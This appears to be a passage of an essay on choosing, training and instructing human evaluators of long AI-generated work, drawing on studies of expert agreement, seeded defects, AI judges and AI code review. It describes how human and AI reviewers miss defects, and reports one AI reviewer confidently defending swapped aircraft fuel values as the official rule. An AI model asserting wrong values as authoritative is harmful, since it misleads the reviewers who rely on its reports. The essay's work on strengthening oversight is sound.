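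Russell and colleagues also compiled the experts' clues into a guide, but they gave it to AI models and not to the non-experts. With the guide, GPT-4o recognised 80% of o1-pro's articles instead of 57%, while o1 dropped from 40% to 13%. The experiment doesn't show whether the guide would have helped a person. Recognising AI text is also of little use to an evaluator who already knows that an AI wrote the report and has to find out whether it is right.

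### Translators and the crowd

Research on machine translation comes closer to finding defects. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) varied the people and the instructions separately. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. A second group of professionals followed a written scheme for marking each error and labelling its type and severity. All of them could see the surrounding document, which matters because some translation errors are visible only when read with other sentences, as *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had pointed out.

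Each group's scores rank ten translation sources, some human and some machine. The table shows the correlation, calculated from the published ranks, between each simple-scale ranking and the ranking from professionals using the scheme.

| Raters using the simple scale | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional translators | 0.99 | 1.00 |

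Replacing crowd workers with professionals drastically changed the Chinese-to-English ranking, but giving professionals the written scheme barely changed it. This seems to strongly support choosing people over writing instructions. However, the comparison favours the professionals because other professionals set the standard, and because the professionals rated each passage three times while the crowd workers rated it only once.

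The scheme mattered more for individual passages, where professionals with and without it agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Finding the errors in one report is like judging individual passages, so the near-perfect agreement on rankings doesn't show that instructions are useless.

Even with the scheme, the strictest professional gave Chinese-to-English translations an error score 1.8 times as high as the most lenient one did. It isn't possible to tell whether the strictest professional found more errors or just objected to more, because the professionals' own judgements were the standard. Seeding the translations with known errors would allow a check.

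### Checking reports and AI judges

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of people evaluating long AI-written research answers: near-experts, who worked near the answer's topic, and deep experts on exactly that topic. Closer expertise made little difference to judgements of whether the answer covered the necessary points or whether its citations supported it. It mattered most for judgements of relevance, where agreement with an AI judge (a model that scores other work) was 43.3% for near-experts and 54.7% for deep experts.

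This doesn't prove that the deep experts were right more often, because agreement with a model isn't the same as accuracy. But the pattern is plausible, since a careful outsider can check whether a source supports a sentence, while judging relevance requires knowing the subject. When the researchers showed evaluators where the AI judge had disagreed with them, both groups insisted on their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to call the difference subjective. An organisation that shows evaluators an AI verdict first may therefore get less independent judgement from near-experts.

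Researchers can also seed defects in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in its output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. If one verdict in ten were wrong, only about a third of their objections would be justified:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.44}{0.1 \times 0.44 + 0.9 \times 0.10} \approx 33\%$$

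They also rarely acted on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Asking them to write down what should change after each objection might help, though the study did not test this.

Seeded defects can also be used for training. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code and gives students feedback as they repair them. The trials of journal reviewers lacked this kind of practice with feedback. The study covers 2,636 sessions and examines how students repair the bugs and what they think they learn, but it does not show that they miss fewer bugs later.

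### How far experts agree

When defects are seeded, we know what an inspector should find. For most long AI work, though, the best available standard is expert opinion, so it matters how often experts agree with each other.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in their fields. On 27 papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms, and the table shows how often the two agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

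| Question about the criticism | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

The agreement in the first row is high largely because the scientists rarely called a criticism incorrect. The two figures imply that each did so about 11% of the time, and two people who did this at random would still agree on 80% of the criticisms. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable when one answer is much more common than the other, and it comes out at 0.82. But the rare answer matters more when choosing evaluators. If both scientists were equally strict, then when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

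Agreement is even lower for proposed research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

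Discussion did not help in general, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It helped only when a researcher reported strong confidence, which was the case in about a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement in those rose from 59% to 68%. These figures compare researchers who had not talked to each other, so the rise isn't just people giving in to their partner. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, and they estimate that experts match the labels on these 77% of the time. Because these pairs are unusually clear, the figure for an ordinary pair of proposals is probably much lower.

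A reader's comment on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the published schedule confirms this. More time might well reduce the disagreements that came from misreading a proposal, which were 17% of the total in an analysis of the recorded discussions. It would probably help less with the 23% that came from different expectations, such as whether a technique will work in other settings, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

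### What disagreement does to tests and instructions

Low agreement makes it hard to tell who is good. Suppose each pair of proposals does have a better one, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. Now suppose an organisation tests candidates against one expert's labels. A candidate who picks the better proposal with probability *q* matches the label with probability

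$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

so any difference between two candidates shrinks by a factor of 2*p* − 1. For the levels of agreement that Baig and colleagues found, this gives:

| Agreement between experts | Expected score of a perfect candidate | Apparent gap between candidates who differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 5 points |
| 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| 77% | 87% | 15 points |

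At 53%, the test needs roughly 17 times as many pairs to detect the same gap as it would with perfect labels. If five experts labeled each pair, the majority would still be right only 72% of the time. If neither proposal in a pair is better and experts only differ in taste, the test selects people who think like whoever wrote the answers.

About 37% of the disagreements in *TASTE* came from misreading, confusing text, unclear expectations about the task, or not knowing earlier work. Clearer documents, a short briefing or a written procedure could remove many of these. But a procedure can settle a disagreement about how much novelty matters only by imposing an answer. Evaluators who follow it will agree more, and if that answer is mistaken, they will all be wrong in the same direction. It is therefore safer to judge a procedure by how many seeded defects people find with it than by how much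 they agree.

### Whether people should still review AI code

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI should replace mandatory human review for most code. He writes that human reviewers tend to approve AI code because it looks right and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. They also can't keep up with the amount of code that AI produces, so the queue grows and review becomes a formality. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

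Monperrus's argument about human reviewers is hard to dismiss, because the professional developers who tested explicit review strategies found at most an eighth of the seeded defects on average, with or without a checklist. The evidence that AI does better is less direct, because Monperrus relies heavily on a benchmark in which agents repair reported problems in real software, and finding an unreported defect is harder.

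Kim and colleagues compare AI and human reviewers more directly, on scientific papers. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, to be correct, highly significant and well supported. The figure was 48% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper, although that reviewer's criticisms were more often correct (92% against 86%). But the AI reviewers could make only five criticisms per paper, which presumably led them to leave out minor ones. In total, the top-rated human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards, 544 against 259.

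Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI code is circular when nobody has written down what the code should do. The reviewing model can check the code only for internal consistency and against what it learned in training, and the model that wrote the code may have learned the same things. In a small test, Zietsman asked four AI reviewers to check five functions that each broke a rule from a specialised field. In 20 attempts, none of them noticed that a medical billing function broke a rule about which diagnosis may come first. Claude missed a swap of two fuel reserve times for aircraft and defended the swapped values as the official rule, while Gemini caught the swap every time.

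Executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests, caught all five defects. For the keypad, one example would be that entering a wrong code, a correct code and then two more wrong codes must not lock the door. Zietsman wrote the specifications knowing where the defects were, so this result is weak evidence that they work. He did not test any people, but they would probably miss the billing rule too unless they worked in medical billing. Newer models may catch violations of more such rules, but a company's unpublished policy is not in public training data.

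Monperrus acknowledges that models may share blind spots and suggests having several independent agents review the code. How much this helps depends on how much their reviews differ. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of the comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this overlap may come from asking every model for its five main points. Even so, a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second human reviewer.

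*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory from what practitioners write about the dispute. It proposes that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. Sauer and colleagues proposed something similar for inspection. However, opinions from blogs and Reddit can suggest such a theory but can't test it.

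Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in open-source projects, the share of merged changes by AI agents that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for changes by people. However, in 40% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. Whether agents' work gets less scrutiny than people's depends on whether this counts as independent review.

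Monperrus is probably right about routine changes that good tests can check, and his argument should get stronger as models improve. His argument is much weaker for work without a specification or tests. In *TASTE*, the best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Both Monperrus and Zietsman would have people spend more time stating exactly what they want. If they are right, organisations should choose evaluators mainly for their subject knowledge, and have them write specifications and read the riskiest work.

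### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an organisation has 2,000 hours a year for evaluating long AI reports, and more reports than it can read. It needs five evaluators and has 20 candidates. The following numbers are all assumptions, chosen to be roughly in line with the evidence:

- Reading a report takes four hours, and each report contains ten serious defects.
- An average evaluator finds 40% of them, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between evaluators.
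- A selection test on one seeded report takes 120 hours, including 80 hours of candidates' time. Its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later results.
- Training takes 100 hours and adds 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points. This is about what remained of the benefit for *BMJ* reviewers after six months.
- Writing, testing and teaching a short procedure takes 50 hours and adds 0.25 standard deviations, or 3.75 points, without slowing anyone down.

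The correlation of 0.3 is the least certain of these. The nearest evidence is MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, which covers a test of research judgement taken by 393 applicants to an AI safety fellowship. Applicants whom mentors later ranked had scored higher than unranked applicants in 63% of pairings, which corresponds to a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3. But the mentors were choosing research fellows, not people to find defects. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools scored as high on average as the top tier of honest applicants, so an organisation should supervise its test.

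By the usual selection formula, taking the top quarter of candidates adds 1.27 × 0.3 × 15, or about 5.7 points. If preparation takes *C* hours and adds *g* points, the evaluators find

$$\frac{2000 - C}{4} \times 10 \times \frac{40 + g}{100}$$

defects in a year.

| Preparation | Hours spent on it | Reports read | Share of defects found | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 40% | 2,000 |
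| Selection test | 120 | 470 | 45.7% | 2,150 |
| Training | 100 | 475 | 44.5% | 2,110 |
| Written procedure | 50 | 488 | 43.8% | 2,130 |
| All three | 270 | 433 | 54.0% | 2,330 |

On these assumptions, the best plan is to do all three and spend the remaining 1,730 hours reading. Evaluators would find 17% more defects than with reading alone, even though they would read 67 fewer reports. The true gain is likely to be smaller, because the table adds the three effects together, and Carver's data suggest that techniques can cancel out some of the advantage of better people. With only 500 hours in total, none of the three would uncover enough extra defects to make up for the lost reading time.

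The plan is sensitive to two of the assumptions, including the selection test's correlation with later results. If that correlation is only 0.1, as it might be for judgements on which experts barely agree, evaluators find about 2,230 defects with training and the procedure, and adding the test lowers this to 2,170. If the correlation is 0.5, evaluators find as many defects with the test alone as they do with all three measures in the table.

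The time the procedure takes also matters. If it makes reading just 10% slower, using all three finds 2,120 defects, while using only the other two finds 2,230. A procedure that evaluators use hundreds of times has to be short, at least for those who don't need every step spelled out.

The organisation also has to decide whether two people should read the same report. An average evaluator finds 40% of the defects in an unread report. If a second average evaluator finds defects independently of the first, they find 40% of the remaining 60%, or 24% of the total. A second reading is therefore worthwhile only if the report's defects matter at least 1.7 times as much as those in the next unread report.

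Once evaluators are at work, the organisation can replace some of these assumptions with data, with little extra work. It can seed a few defects in reports the evaluators are already reading, tell them afterwards which ones they missed, and remove the defects before anyone uses the reports. After a few months, the organisation could begin to see from the scores whether the same people keep doing well, and the evaluators would have received some of the feedback that inspectors rarely get.
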